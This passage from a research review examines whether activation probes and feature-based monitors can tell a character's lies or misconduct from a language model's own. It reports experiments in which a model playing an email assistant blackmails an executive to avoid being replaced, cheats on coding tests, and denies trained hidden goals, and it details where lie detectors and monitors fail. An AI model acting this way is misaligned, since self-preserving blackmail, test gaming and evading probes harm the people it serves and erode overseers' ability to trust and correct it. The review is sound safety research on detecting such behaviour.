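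If this explanation is right, claims about the aether should have higher truth scores after a model playing Darwin has defended the aether for several turns, but Darwin's other outdated beliefs should not, though nobody has tested this.

The probes may also have measured different things. Lampinen and colleagues checked one possibility by comparing their probe with one trained without opposite day, and both reversed in much the same way. But opposite day only separates the truth from an answer that an explicit instruction demands, not from one that suits a role.

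Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, showed how much a gap in a probe's training data can matter. In a simple game, the prompt gives a secret number, 0 or 1, which the model should report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. The true answer and the required answer are always the same in conversations with allies, so a probe trained only on those can't learn to distinguish them. Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B to deceive rivals. On conversations with rivals, the ally-trained probe had an AUROC of 0.006, an almost perfect reversal, while a probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations. The true number could still be read from the activations, though the probe may only have found a copy of it from the prompt.

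A reversed margin in the chakra conversation therefore doesn't show that Gemma's activations no longer encoded which answers were right. To find out, researchers would have to train a probe on answers from many role-play conversations, labelled by what is actually true, and test it on new roles. If the margin still reversed, that would be much stronger evidence that the truth signal depends on what the character believes.

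The choice of probe also affects results for the historical characters. For character training on Llama, the gap between accepted and rejected falsehoods at layer 56 was 0.04 with the original probe, 0.20 with a retrained one, and 0.39 with the original direction and a scale recalibrated on the trained model. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found that the layer matters too. In early layers of Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained on statements like "The city of Paris is in France" misclassified almost all of their negated forms, but this problem disappeared in the middle layers. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, studied probes for whether a model recognizes that it is being tested. Changing only the wording around the same tasks produced directions with an average cosine similarity of 0.37.

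The two studies had no models in common, so the choice of models can't be ruled out as an explanation. But a role can affect Llama 3.3 70B. Ying and colleagues gave it the one-sentence prompt "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world" and read the activations on the assistant's words. Because the user had asked for false statements, they labelled false statements as honest and true statements as lies. Probes trained on ordinary facts scored about 0.55, so their outputs matched neither the facts nor the request. A probe trained on all the data did well in every context, so its outputs matched the facts in ordinary contexts and the request when the model was playing a liar.

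Jayabahu's probe kept tracking the facts when the model lied, while this one switched to the standard set by the role. They behaved differently because the researchers labelled the examples differently. To distinguish Darwin's beliefs from the model's own, a monitor would need training examples in which the two conflict, labelled according to present knowledge rather than what fits the role of Darwin.

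## Whether characters and the assistant share the same features for wrongdoing

Truth probes can't detect a theft the model describes accurately, so a monitor for misconduct might look instead for features that represent malice, desperation or a plan to deceive. It would then matter whether those features respond only to the model's own conduct or also to that of characters it reads about and plays.

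According to the shared-feature hypothesis, a model uses the same feature for a trait or state, such as desperation, in anyone in the text, including the assistant. A network learns its concepts of human traits from text about people and characters, and Marks and colleagues argue that it reuses those concepts for the assistant. They give three examples from Claude models. An "inner conflict" feature is active when the assistant faces an ethical dilemma and in stories about characters who face one. A feature for holding back one's true thoughts is active when the assistant fails to reveal something it knows and in stories about secretive people. A "panic" feature is active in response to a threat to shut the model down and to descriptions of people panicking.

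The rival hypothesis is that models have separate features for wrongdoing they depict and wrongdoing they commit.

| Test | Prediction if features are shared | Prediction if features are separate |
|---|---|---|
| Find a feature in stories about thieves | It is also active when the assistant steals | It is inactive when the assistant steals |
| Steer with a direction computed from stories | The assistant acts differently | Only its writing about characters changes |
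| Monitor a feature found in real misconduct | It also flags crime fiction | It flags only the assistant's misconduct |

A few examples can't show how often characters and the assistant share features. Marks and colleagues also warn that features reused from pretraining may be easier to interpret than features learned later. In that case, researchers would find shared features more often than separate ones, even if both were common.

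### From a character's desperation to the assistant's blackmail

Sofroniew and colleagues computed emotion vectors for Claude Sonnet 4.5 from stories about characters, not from anything the assistant did, so steering with these vectors allows a direct test of whether characters and the assistant share features. For each emotion, the researchers used 12 stories on each of 100 topics. They used only the activations from the 50th token onwards, when the emotion should be apparent, and removed the directions that explained half of the variation in emotionally neutral transcripts.

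They then used the vectors in a test where the model acts as Alex, an AI email assistant at a fictional company. Alex learns from the company's emails that another AI system will soon replace it and that Kyle, the executive in charge of the change, is having an affair. The table shows how often the model blackmailed Kyle when the researchers added or subtracted a vector at 5% of the usual size of the activations.

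| Steering | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% |

A general disturbance would not explain this pattern, since steering towards either "happy" or "sad" lowered the blackmail rate. That rate also does not count some misconduct. Moderate steering towards "angry" increased blackmail, but under stronger steering the model instead revealed the affair to the whole company, which gave up its leverage over Kyle.

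The "desperate" vector also responded to two different parties in one unsteered transcript. It became much more active when Kyle begged a colleague to keep the affair secret, and it was active again when the model, as Alex, noted that it had seven minutes left and decided to blackmail Kyle. An alarm on this vector could have gone off at Kyle's email, before the model had done anything. It could also go off during ordinary fiction, because Sofroniew and colleagues found that the vectors track a character's emotions while Claude writes a story.

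This is good evidence that the model uses a shared representation of desperation. But desperation is a motive, and a desperate character may ask for help instead. The experiment doesn't show that the model has a single feature for blackmail that it uses regardless of who commits it.

The experiment has two further limits. The researchers used an earlier snapshot of Sonnet 4.5, because the final version recognised the scenario as a test too often to blackmail anyone. The model was also playing a character, Alex. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) argues that giving a character an objective in a prompt does not make that objective the model's own. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that a model in a staged scenario may be playing a deceptive character without any deceptive intent. If the model treated Alex as fictional, the vectors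 carried over from one set of characters to another, which is weaker evidence about the assistant.

A second experiment largely avoids this problem because it used programming tasks instead of a drama about office politics. Sofroniew and colleagues gave the model seven tasks whose tests it could not pass honestly. It could admit this or cheat, for example by writing code that worked only on the test cases. The rate of cheating rose from about 5% with strong steering away from "desperate" to about 70% with strong steering towards it. A vector from stories about characters therefore changed what the assistant did on tasks close to its normal work. In one example of cheating under "desperate" steering, the model's written reasoning showed no clear sign of desperation.

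Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, suggests that the vectors may track situations that people tend to describe in emotional language, such as running out of options, rather than emotions themselves. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, the "desperate" vector rose while the model was failing at a task and fell once it found a shortcut, even if the shortcut was a cheat. Peiris takes this as a sign that the vector tracks the situation. But a desperate person who found a way out would also feel relieved, so the result would also fit a vector that tracks emotion.

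Both accounts also allow characters and the assistant to share features, since either can run out of options. The accounts differ in what a monitor would miss. If the emotion vectors track only the part of a situation that people describe emotionally, a model that calmly hides what it has done might not activate them. According to Peiris, Anthropic reported readings from sparse autoencoder features for such episodes of concealment, but none from the emotion vectors.

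### The toxic persona feature

Starting from a model's misconduct and looking for the features behind it gives similar evidence. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) studied versions of GPT-4o that misbehaved broadly after training on bad advice or insecure code. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on the activations of the model's middle layer. They compared how active the features were on the same 44 prompts before and after the harmful training, and selected the 1,000 whose activation had increased most. They then steered the model with each of these and identified the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment.

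The researchers called the strongest one the "toxic persona" feature. In web text, it was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. In chats, it responded strongly to jailbreaks (prompts meant to get round a model's safety training) that tell the model to adopt a persona. When the researchers increased the feature's activation in the original GPT-4o, the model answered like a comically evil character and recommended more illegal acts, but it did not make more factual errors. Reducing the activation in the misaligned versions suppressed their misbehaviour.

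So the feature that is active when a narrator quotes a villain also contributes to bad behaviour by the assistant, as the shared-feature hypothesis predicts. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found something similar in four open-weight models. Steering a single feature caused an aligned model to give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. When they searched a million web documents for text linked to the features that had this effect, they found recurring stories about villains and domination.

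The toxic persona feature is still useful for comparing versions of a model. Its increase separated all the misaligned models that Wang and colleagues examined from the aligned ones. It also rose noticeably when only 5% of the training examples were bad, before the model gave any misaligned answers in their main test. Every version answered the same prompts, so the change had to come from the model. In ordinary chats the prompts vary, so a high reading might only reflect text the user pasted in, such as a chapter of a crime novel.

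Some of the other features seem at first to support the rival hypothesis. Wang and colleagues found three features for sarcasm, each of which responded most to a different kind of web text:

- long passages of sarcastic bad advice
- sarcasm in reports of what someone said
- sarcastic quotes from fictional characters

The three features' directions were more similar to each other than those of random features but not identical, so the model has partly separate features for different frames. But in chats, all three were most active on instructions to behave as a sarcastic assistant, and raising any of them made GPT-4o misbehave. The features don't separate sarcasm that the model depicts from sarcasm that it uses itself.

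The method could also have missed a feature specific to the assistant's own misconduct. The sparse autoencoder learned its dictionary from pretraining text, which contains few examples of the assistant acting, so the dictionary might not include any such feature that later training created. The results are therefore much better evidence for shared features than against separate ones.

### Distance from the default assistant

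If a model uses the same features for a character's wrongdoing and the assistant's, a monitor needs a second signal to distinguish the two. That signal could be how far the model has moved from its default persona.

In 2025, Anthropic researchers proposed persona vectors, which are directions for traits such as evil and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). Marks and colleagues report that the same vectors respond both to a prompt that elicits a trait and to training that instils it. An "evil" vector can therefore detect that the model is expressing evil, but not whether it is playing a villain on request or has itself become more malicious.

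Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, measured the departure from the default persona directly. They prompted three models with 27 to 70 billion parameters to play 275 roles, from consultants to ghosts, and to answer 240 questions in each. They also recorded answers to the same questions without a role, then computed a direction:

assistant axis = average activation as the default assistant − average activation in the other roles

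A reply's position along this axis shows how similar its activations are to the default assistant's. The position is related to safety. Some jailbreaks assign the model a harmful persona, and without steering they succeeded 65% to 89% of the time. Steering towards the assistant's end made harmful replies much less common. The researchers also tried activation capping, which changes activations only when they move too far from the assistant:

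new activation = activation + (minimum position − current position) × axis direction

Here the axis direction has length 1, and the correction applies only when the current position is below the minimum. The correction reduced harmful replies by nearly 60% without lowering the models' scores on tests of ability.

But a model can move away from the assistant without doing anything wrong. In Lu and colleagues' simulated conversations, models stayed within the assistant's usual range when they helped with writing, and requests for edits kept them there, but requests to write in a particular voice moved them away. A model would therefore probably move further away when it speaks as a novel's villain than when it edits the villain's lines, although neither is misconduct. The angel and demon roles were also about equally far from the assistant, even though the demon role led to more harmful answers.

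Combining the axis with a shared feature for wrongdoing would only partly solve the problem. The table shows what the two signals would probably look like in four cases.

| What the assistant does | Wrongdoing feature | Distance from the default assistant | Is this its own wrongdoing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarises Marta's confession to theft | Active | Small | No |
| Plays Marta in a game | Active | Large | No |
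| Plays Marta and sends a real transfer | Active | Large | Yes |
| Steals without playing anyone else | Active | Small | Yes |

The axis gives the summary the same reading as the theft without a role, and it gives the two versions of the game the same reading as each other. It measures which persona is speaking, but a monitor has to identify who did the act.

Lu and colleagues found that replies near the assistant end of the axis were very rarely harmful, so models may rarely steal unless they are playing another character. However, the study tested whether models would answer harmful questions, not whether they would do something harmful to complete a task. In the break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in 2026, nothing suggested that the Claude models were playing another character, so their positions on the axis might have looked normal.

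The direction that represents the assistant varies by language. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026), this direction had an average cosine similarity to the English one of 0.92 in languages with plentiful training text and 0.71 in languages with little. A threshold set on English chats could therefore misclassify an ordinary reply in a language with little training text as a change of persona.

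OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, published in December 2025, describes a feature that is another possible signal. Its activation fell more in the misaligned versions of GPT-4o than that of any other feature in the model's dictionary, and raising it brought their misalignment below 1%. The feature is most active at the marker that opens the assistant's message, so it may help to represent whose turn is starting. But it is also active on clear explanatory writing from the web, and lowering it made answers more whimsical. Low activation could therefore result from a request for a poem rather than from misalignment.

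### Separating role-play from stories

Features that mark the frame (default assistant, persona or story) would be more useful to a monitor. Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Many Are My Names*, looked for such features in Gemma-3-4B, using 42,500 samples. The model responded to messages expressing 25 emotions, either as the default assistant or as one of four personas (a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog). In a third setting, it wrote stories about characters with the same emotions. The researchers read the features mainly at the boundary between the user's message and the reply, and steered with each one to find out what it did.

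Some features produced typical assistant behaviour, such as offering help or reassurance. Others affected whether the model spoke as a character, which the researchers call Immersive Simulation Mode, or stayed detached. When they lowered the two clearest immersion features, the model sounded like an assistant trying to portray the character instead of speaking as the character. The table shows how often each kind of feature was active.

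| Setting | Features for assistant traits | One of the immersion features |
|---|---|---|
| Default assistant | 82% on average | 4% |
| Role-play | 57% on average | 45% to 100%, depending on the persona |
| Story | At most 2% | 100% |

Together, these features could often distinguish the three settings. Assistant traits without immersion suggest the default assistant, both together suggest role-play, and immersion alone suggests a story. The assistant axis can't separate role-play from a story as directly, because it measures only the distance from the default persona. There would still be errors, since the immersion feature was active in only 45% of the English teacher's replies and, in the default setting, in 23% of replies to one group of messages expressing stress.

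The study also provides some evidence for shared features. When the researchers steered the default assistant with features that affected tone, at least 94% of them, including ones typical of the personas, had a consistent effect. But the study can't show how many features are shared, because Danilov and colleagues discarded any feature that was about equally common in every setting. This helps find markers of the frame, but it also removes the features that a model uses for everyone.

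Danilov and colleagues did not test wrongdoing, and none of their personas was a villain. A direct test would compare a theft with an authorised payment in four situations where the assistant:

- discusses the transfer
- quotes someone who made it
- speaks as a character who made it
- makes it with a real tool

For each feature, researchers would subtract the activation for the payment from the activation for the theft. A shared feature for theft would show a similar difference in all four situations, while a feature for committed theft would show a difference only when the assistant made the transfer. The test should also include a role-play in which the transfer really goes through, because otherwise a feature that marks the absence of role-play could look like a feature for committed theft.

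### How a model can share features and still track who did it

Even if every feature for wrongdoing turned out to be shared, the model could still represent who was responsible. Suppose it represents Marta's theft and its own as follows:

activation for Marta's theft = theft vector + marker for Marta

activation for the assistant's theft = theft vector + marker for the assistant

A monitor that reads only the theft vector gets the same result whoever committed the theft, although the full activations differ. Feng and Steinhardt's binding vectors for names and countries work this way. Models that use such vectors are expected to share content features, because a marker linking the theft to a person removes the need for a separate theft feature for each person. Shared features are therefore weak evidence against the view that a model tracks who did what. However, nobody has shown that models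 use such markers for wrongdoing, or that the assistant has one.

Attention could also distinguish a character's wrongdoing from the assistant's, as it may for emotions. The theft feature might be active only at the words where Marta confesses, and the link to her might depend on which attention heads later retrieve that information. A monitor that averages the theft feature's activation over a whole conversation would lose that link.

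The researchers applied the steering throughout the blackmail evaluation, so the experiment can't show whether the model keeps track of whose desperation it is. The steering may have made Alex seem more desperate, made Kyle seem more desperate and easier to threaten, or both. Steering only on Kyle's emails, and then only on Alex's reasoning, could separate these effects. If the model tracks each character's desperation separately, the first should mainly change how it describes Kyle's state of mind, and the second how it describes Alex's. Comparing the blackmail rates would then show whose desperation affects them more.

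## Whether lie detectors separate a character's falsehood from the model's own

The argument's fourth premise is that the signals researchers use to detect wrongdoing distinguish a character's wrongdoing from the model's own. Lie detectors are the best test of this premise because researchers have built many of them and chatbots often make false statements in character.

A lie detector can raise a false alarm or miss a real lie. Suppose a user asks for a crime story in which Marta tells her client that the account is frozen. Flagging that line would be a false alarm, since nobody is deceiving the user. Now suppose a shop's chatbot plays a salesman called Sam and tells a customer that a coat is waterproof, although the model represents that it isn't. A detector that ignored everything said in character would avoid the false alarm about Marta but miss this real lie to a customer.

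### How researchers train a lie detector

Most detectors that read activations are linear probes, and they differ mainly in the examples they learn from. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes a common method that uses pairs of instructions. Researchers take a true statement, such as one about the size of the blue whale, and put it in the assistant's turn after each of two prompts. One prompt tells the model to pretend to be an honest person, and the other a deceptive one. They record the activations at each token of the statement and train a probe to predict which prompt the model received. They leave out the last five tokens so that the probe can't learn from whether the statement turns out to be true.

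The detector scores a new reply by averaging the probe's output over the reply's tokens, and flags the reply if the score is above a threshold.

The model did not write these statements, and none of them is a lie. The probe learns how the activations differ between the two instructions, and researchers hope that the same difference appears when a model lies of its own accord. But the "deceptive person" in the prompt is a character, so the method uses role-play to find a direction meant to detect the model's own lies.

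In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) instead trained a probe on the model's activations at its "yes" or "no" to a follow-up question asking whether it had lied. The model had first answered a question about a city, under a prompt that told it to be honest, to lie and then confess, or to lie and then deny it.

Researchers usually set a lie detector's threshold using ordinary requests. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026), for example, used 10,000 samples from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions, and chose the threshold that flagged 1% of them. When Cooney and colleagues rebuilt a well-known instruction-pair probe, they found that its published code set the threshold using scores for single tokens, although the probe scores a whole reply by its average token score. Correcting the threshold reduced the share of lies the probe caught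 in a role-playing test from 96% to 73.2%. A false-alarm rate of 1% on everyday instructions is also a poor predictor of the rate on crime fiction.

### Fifteen characters with false beliefs

Von Klinski and colleagues ran the largest test of whether detectors miss falsehoods told in character. They wrote system prompts (instructions a developer places before a conversation) for 15 characters whose beliefs contradict established facts. Five are present-day characters, such as a flat-earther and an astrologer. Five come from fiction, such as a wizard from the Harry Potter books and a Party member from *1984*, and five come from history, such as a medieval physician. The prompts described the character, as in "You are a staunch flat-earther", but did not include instructions on how to answer.

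Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B each answered 1,486 yes-or-no questions twice, once as the default assistant and once in character, for a total of 8,916 responses. The researchers kept a question only if all three models answered it correctly as the assistant and wrongly as the character, and the first author checked the results by hand. The models wrote these answers themselves, whereas Sturgeon and colleagues put their historical characters' claims in the user's turn.

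The labels follow the default assistant's belief, so the flat-earther's answer counts as a lie. A high AUROC here means a probe rates true answers as more honest than false ones. The figures are averages over the 15 characters. Von Klinski and colleagues tested eight probes from earlier work, a version of one of these that they adapted to chats, and a new probe of their own.

In the simplest test, most of the earlier probes scored between 0.86 and 0.94. But every true answer in that test follows the assistant's prompt and every false answer follows a character's, so a probe that detected only the kind of prompt would score perfectly. Several of the probes were trained on data with the same flaw.

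The researchers therefore built a second test, called shared-persona prefill, which puts both answers after the character's prompt. One text has the flat-earther prompt, a question and the flat-earther's false answer. The other replaces that answer with the assistant's true one. Since the prompts are identical, the probe has to tell the texts apart by their answers. The table gives the results for Llama 3.3 70B.

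| What the probe learned from | Each answer after its own prompt | Both answers after the character's prompt |
|---|---|---|
| True and false statements outside a chat | 0.628 | 0.607 |
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 |
| Instructions to be honest or untruthful | 0.921 | 0.824 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 |
| Scenes where a character has a reason to lie or tell the truth | 0.941 | 0.819 |
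| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 |
| Replies that repeat or contradict facts in the prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 |
| "Yes" and "no" to "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.549 | 0.325 |
| "Yes" and "no" to "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.196 | 0.655 |
| New probe: true and false statements, plus forced wrong answers | 0.980 | 0.976 |

The "Did you lie?" probe's score of 0.328 is worse than guessing, meaning that it rated the character's false answer as more honest than the true one about two-thirds of the time. The character's prompt seems to be responsible, rather than the insertion of text, because the results improved when the researchers put both answers after the assistant's prompt, which also requires inserting one of them. There, the "Did you lie?" probe scored 0.991 and the probe trained on honest and dishonest instructions scored 0.819. The low score may reflect what the character believes,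 since a flat-earther would be lying if he said that the Earth is round.

The failures were often worse on the Gemma models. The "Did you lie?" probe fell from 1.000 to 0.171 on Gemma 4, and the probe trained on honest and untruthful instructions fell from 0.982 to 0.201 on Gemma 3. The new probe scored at least 0.900 on all three models, though on Gemma 3 the probe trained on replies that contradict the prompt did slightly better (0.934 versus 0.900).

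### What the probes had learned instead

When a prompt tells a model to play a character with false beliefs, the model is less likely to give the true answer. That answer also contradicts the character's beliefs and violates the instruction to play the character. A probe meant to detect truth could be detecting any of these properties instead. Von Klinski and colleagues built a test for each property, in which the true answer always has that property.

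| Property | How the test sets it against truth | Earlier probes scoring below 0.5 on Llama | New probe on Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | A quiz rewards wrong answers, so the model comes to expect them | 1 of 9 | 1.000 |
| Persona belief | The prompt says that Nora privately thinks 7 × 6 is 13, but leaves the answer open | 1 of 9 | 1.000 |
| Compliance | The prompt demands square brackets, and the answers to 7 + 6 are "(13)" and "[11]" | 8 of 9 | 1.000 |

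The main problem was that most of the earlier probes confused compliance with honesty. They rated a wrong sum in the requested brackets as more honest than a correct sum in the wrong brackets, and the "Did you lie?" probe scored 0.141. The exception was the probe based on "Are you being deceptive?", which scored 0.956, but its direction was backwards in the simplest persona test, so this is hardly a success. If the shop had instructed its chatbot to call every coat waterproof, Sam's lie would be compliant, and a probe that mistakes compliance for honesty could miss it.

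The new probe's training data break the link between truth and two of these properties. Two-thirds of the examples are ordinary true and false statements, half of which contain "not". The rest are questions for which the prompt dictates a wrong answer. For example, the prompt tells the model always to answer "No" and then asks whether oxygen has the symbol O. The data include both replies, with "Yes" labelled honest and "No" labelled deceptive. Of the probability the models assign to the two replies, more than 99% goes to the dictated wrong answer.

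Training on both ordinary statements and forced wrong answers pushes a probe to rely more on truth than on likelihood, as a simplified case shows. Let *t* be 1 for a true answer and −1 for a false one, and let *l* be 1 for the answer the model finds likelier and −1 for the other. Suppose the probe's score is α*t* + β*l*, with α and β at least 0. If the true version of an ordinary statement is the likelier one, *l* = *t* and the score is (α + β)*t*, so even a probe that uses only likelihood (α = 0) gets every example right. With a forced wrong answer, *l* = −*t* and the score is (α − β)*t*, which has the right sign only if α is larger than β. The same reasoning applies to compliance.

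The forced wrong answers account for most of the final improvement. Without them, the same kind of probe scored 0.105 on the compliance test and 0.885 when both answers came after the character's prompt. Adding them, on the same subjects, raised the scores to 1.000 and 0.975. Earlier, reading the activations at the marker that ends the assistant's turn, instead of at the statement's last token, had raised the score of the probe trained outside a chat from 0.607 to 0.898.

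The perfect scores on likelihood and compliance are unsurprising, because von Klinski and colleagues designed the training data to separate those properties from truth. The result on the 15 characters is more informative, because no training example contains a character with false beliefs. In these tests, Llama's activations still marked a false claim as false while the model asserted it in character. The same may have been true in the chakra conversation, where Lampinen and colleagues' truth probe reversed, but that conversation had many turns, whereas these tests used single questions and set the character with a prompt.

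There are probably other misleading properties that nobody has identified. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored at least 0.990 on all three of the special tests but only 0.171 when both answers came after the character's prompt. This may be because the prompt about Nora only describes her view, which a model can read about without adopting, while the flat-earther's prompt tells the model to be the flat-earther.

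### Why some fictional characters are hardest

The new probe scored lowest on a fictional character for all three models, in both arrangements of the prompts. On Llama, when both answers came after the character's prompt, it scored 1.000 for the conspiracy theorist and 0.998 for the medieval physician, but 0.892 for the wizard and 0.894 for a citizen of the Federation from *Star Trek*. On Gemma 3, it scored only 0.693 for the wizard.

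Von Klinski and colleagues suggest that models entangle facts about these worlds with facts about the real world because the training text describes the worlds at length and consistently. This fits Ying and colleagues' finding that truth probes trained on other kinds of fact also detect what is true within novels. If "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" scores as true, the wizard's claims about magical animals may also score closer to true. But not all fictional characters are hard for the probe. On Llama, it scored 0.997 for a Nazi governor of New York in a world where Germany won the war. His claims may be easier to recognise as false because that world directly contradicts well-known history.

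### False alarms on fiction

The new probe is good at detecting when a character's claim contradicts what the default assistant would say. This doesn't separate a character's falsehood from the model's own, because the model's own falsehoods also contradict what the default assistant would say. To get a perfect score in the test with shared prompts, the probe would have to rate every false claim below every true one, including claims in a game that the user asked for. Labelling a character's false claims as lies makes sense when a developer's hidden prompt turns a chatbot into a flat-earther without the user knowing, but it would be a false alarm when the user asks to argue with a flat-earther for practice.

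Their tests also contain no stories with lying characters. In a story where Marta falsely tells her client that an account is frozen, the default assistant has no belief about the account. A probe that detects contradictions of known facts might therefore miss the lie, while a probe that detects an intention to deceive might respond to Marta's intention.

There is some evidence that lie detectors fail to separate a character's falsehoods from the model's own. Natarajan and colleagues observed that an instruction-pair probe on Gemma 2 9B flagged many harmless examples in which the model was writing fiction. They give no rate, so we can't tell how common the problem is. They also cite earlier work in which similar probes flagged fiction and role-play, possibly because the probes were separating factual text from creative text.

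The same probe made the opposite mistake when a role called for lying. In one test, the model played a Boeing spokesperson instructed to protect the company's reputation, even if this meant leaving things out. An airline executive asked whether Boeing had known about software problems before the 737 MAX crashes, and the probe flagged the truthful answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may classify the truth as deceptive when lying is the proper thing to do in the role, which resembles the confusion with compliance. The probe's AUROC was 0.374 on the set of tests that includes this kind of pressure.

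The researchers tried to improve the probes by writing instruction pairs for 16 types of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and lying under pressure. The choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance across 2,000 probes, while the choice of facts explained only 2.5%. Using the best type for each of ten test sets raised the average AUROC from 0.689 to 0.797, but the researchers picked those types after seeing the results. When they chose a single probe in advance, using separate examples, the average was 0.721.

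Seven more pairs served as controls for harmless behaviour, including jokes and role-play. The scores from their probes correlated more with each other than with the deception probes' scores. This suggests that Gemma's activations separate role-play from deception to some degree, even though the ordinary instruction-pair probe does not. A detector might use both signals, or combine one of them with the immersion features that Danilov and colleagues found to be active when a model wrote stories.

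Some of the errors may come from the labels. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* examines a test from the same collection as the Boeing example, in which the model plays an agent who hides a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered with stage directions about its posture and gaze, as if writing a scene. When a user then told it to stop role-playing, it almost always returned to its ordinary identity. Labeling its answer a lie assumes an intention to deceive that the model may not have had. In other cases, a prompt may change what the model believes. After a plausible prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, it was very hard to talk out of that claim, so it may have believed what it said.

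*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* also points out that it is unclear what a correct detector of falsehoods should do during a game. One could count everything the model says as false, even when its character is honest, or hold that fiction is neither true nor false. Researchers first have to decide which errors matter for a given product, because building a better probe can't settle the question.

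### Denials of a hidden goal

The truth of a model's statement about itself is harder to judge than that of a statement about the world, because it may depend on which model, or even which character, is answering. Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models to have a secret and deny it. One set of models, for example, assumed that the user was a woman and used feminine grammar in translations, but denied knowing the user's gender. The models admitted the secret in their written reasoning, which is evidence that the denials were lies. The instruction-pair probe's AUROC fell from 0.91 on lies that a prompt had requested to 0.75 on these denials, and the "Did you lie?" probe's fell from 0.87 to 0.75.

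A larger dataset and a more powerful probe gave better results in October 2026. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) collected 163,016 conversations, about half of which contain a statement that contradicts the preceding text or common knowledge. Their most powerful probe is a small transformer that reads several layers and many tokens at once. They tested it on eight models trained to deny a hidden goal, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues. Each model denied both a goal it had and goals it didn't, and the researchers removed its written reasoning before scoring the denials.

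The AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of the eight models, 0.81 and 0.83 for the two with a secret about gender, and 0.63 for one trained to do badly at mathematics on purpose. That last model may not have been representing its goal when it denied having one, since the AUROC rose to 0.93 when the conversation included an example of the behaviour.

In one comparison, two models gave the same denial of having a particular goal, which was a lie from the model that had the goal and honest from the other. The probe flagged 94% of the lies and 3% of the honest denials. The text alone could not distinguish them, so the probe must have detected something about the model that was speaking. However, it did no better than asking each model whether it had responded truthfully and comparing the probabilities of its possible answers. The median AUROC was 0.913 for asking and 0.908 for the probe.

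Hollinsworth and colleagues gave the eighth model a secret goal that belonged to only one of its personas. They trained it to steer business customers towards a fictional cloud company called Bird Labs and to deny doing so, but to behave like the original model with users on the free tier. When asked, it told both groups that it didn't have the goal.

| Who is asking | AUROC | Denials of its own goal that the probe flagged | False alarms on honest denials |
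|---|---|---|---|
| Business customer | 0.997 | 94% | 2% |
| Free user | 0.75 | 2% | 2% |

The researchers suggest that the free-tier persona may "believe" it has no such goal. If so, the probe is right about the persona but doesn't help an investigator, because the same network will mislead the next business customer. Marks and colleagues raised the same problem with their imagined switch from Alice to Bob. Hollinsworth and colleagues conclude that probing a model while its scheming persona is inactive may reveal nothing.

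This result seems to conflict with the one on the 15 characters, where a probe recovered the default assistant's belief while another character was speaking. The kind of statement may explain the difference. Llama stores one set of facts about the Moon landing, which every character can use or contradict. But it may not store whether "I have no hidden goal" is true separately from the persona that "I" refers to. Nobody has tested both kinds of statement with the same model and probe.

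Lie detectors also depend on a conflict between a model's statements and its internal representations, so they may miss a model that sincerely endorses a harmful aim. Haralambiev (2026), in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, found this with two small models trained to justify hostile replies as protecting people.

### How many alarms would be false

Even a detector with a high AUROC can produce mostly false alarms if real lies are rare. In an invented example, a chatbot writes 10,000 replies, of which 500 are written in the voice of fictional liars and 5 are real lies. The detector catches 4 of the real lies and flags 2% of ordinary replies. At first it also flags 40% of the fiction, but its makers later reduce that to 2%.

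| Kind of reply | Number | Alarms when it fires on 40% of fiction | Alarms when it fires on 2% of fiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 9,495 | 190 | 190 |
| Fictional liars | 500 | 200 | 10 |
| Real lies | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 10,000 | 394 | 204 |

The detector at first raises about 390 false alarms, about half of them on the 5% of replies that contain fictional liars. Lowering the false-alarm rate on those replies removes 190 false alarms. About 200 remain, nearly all from ordinary replies, so a reviewer still reads 50 harmless replies for each lie. The share of alarms that are real rises only from 1% to 2%. For half of the alarms to be real, the detector could raise only 4 false alarms in 9,995 replies, a rate of 0.04%.

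Raising the threshold lowers the false-alarm rate but can lose most of the detections. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested probes on records of AI agents working with software tools. The probe for false statements had an AUROC of 0.979, and it detected 56.8% of the records with such statements when the threshold allowed false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% when it allowed 1%. If these rates held in the invented example, with the same false-alarm rate for fiction, the 2% threshold would catch about 3 lies and raise 200 false alarms, or about 70 per lie. The 1% threshold would catch about 1 lie and raise 100 false alarms, which is a worse ratio.

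False alarms also add up over long tasks. Hollinsworth and colleagues had agents carry out hidden side tasks while doing legitimate computer work. With false alarms on 1% of harmless steps, one of their probes flagged 66% to 92% of the steps after the side task began, depending on the model. The largest Qwen model took an average of 66 steps per task. If false alarms were independent, the probability of at least one in an honest task of that length would be 1 − 0.99⁶⁶, or about 48%. In practice they probably cluster in certain tasks, so fewer honest tasks would trigger one.

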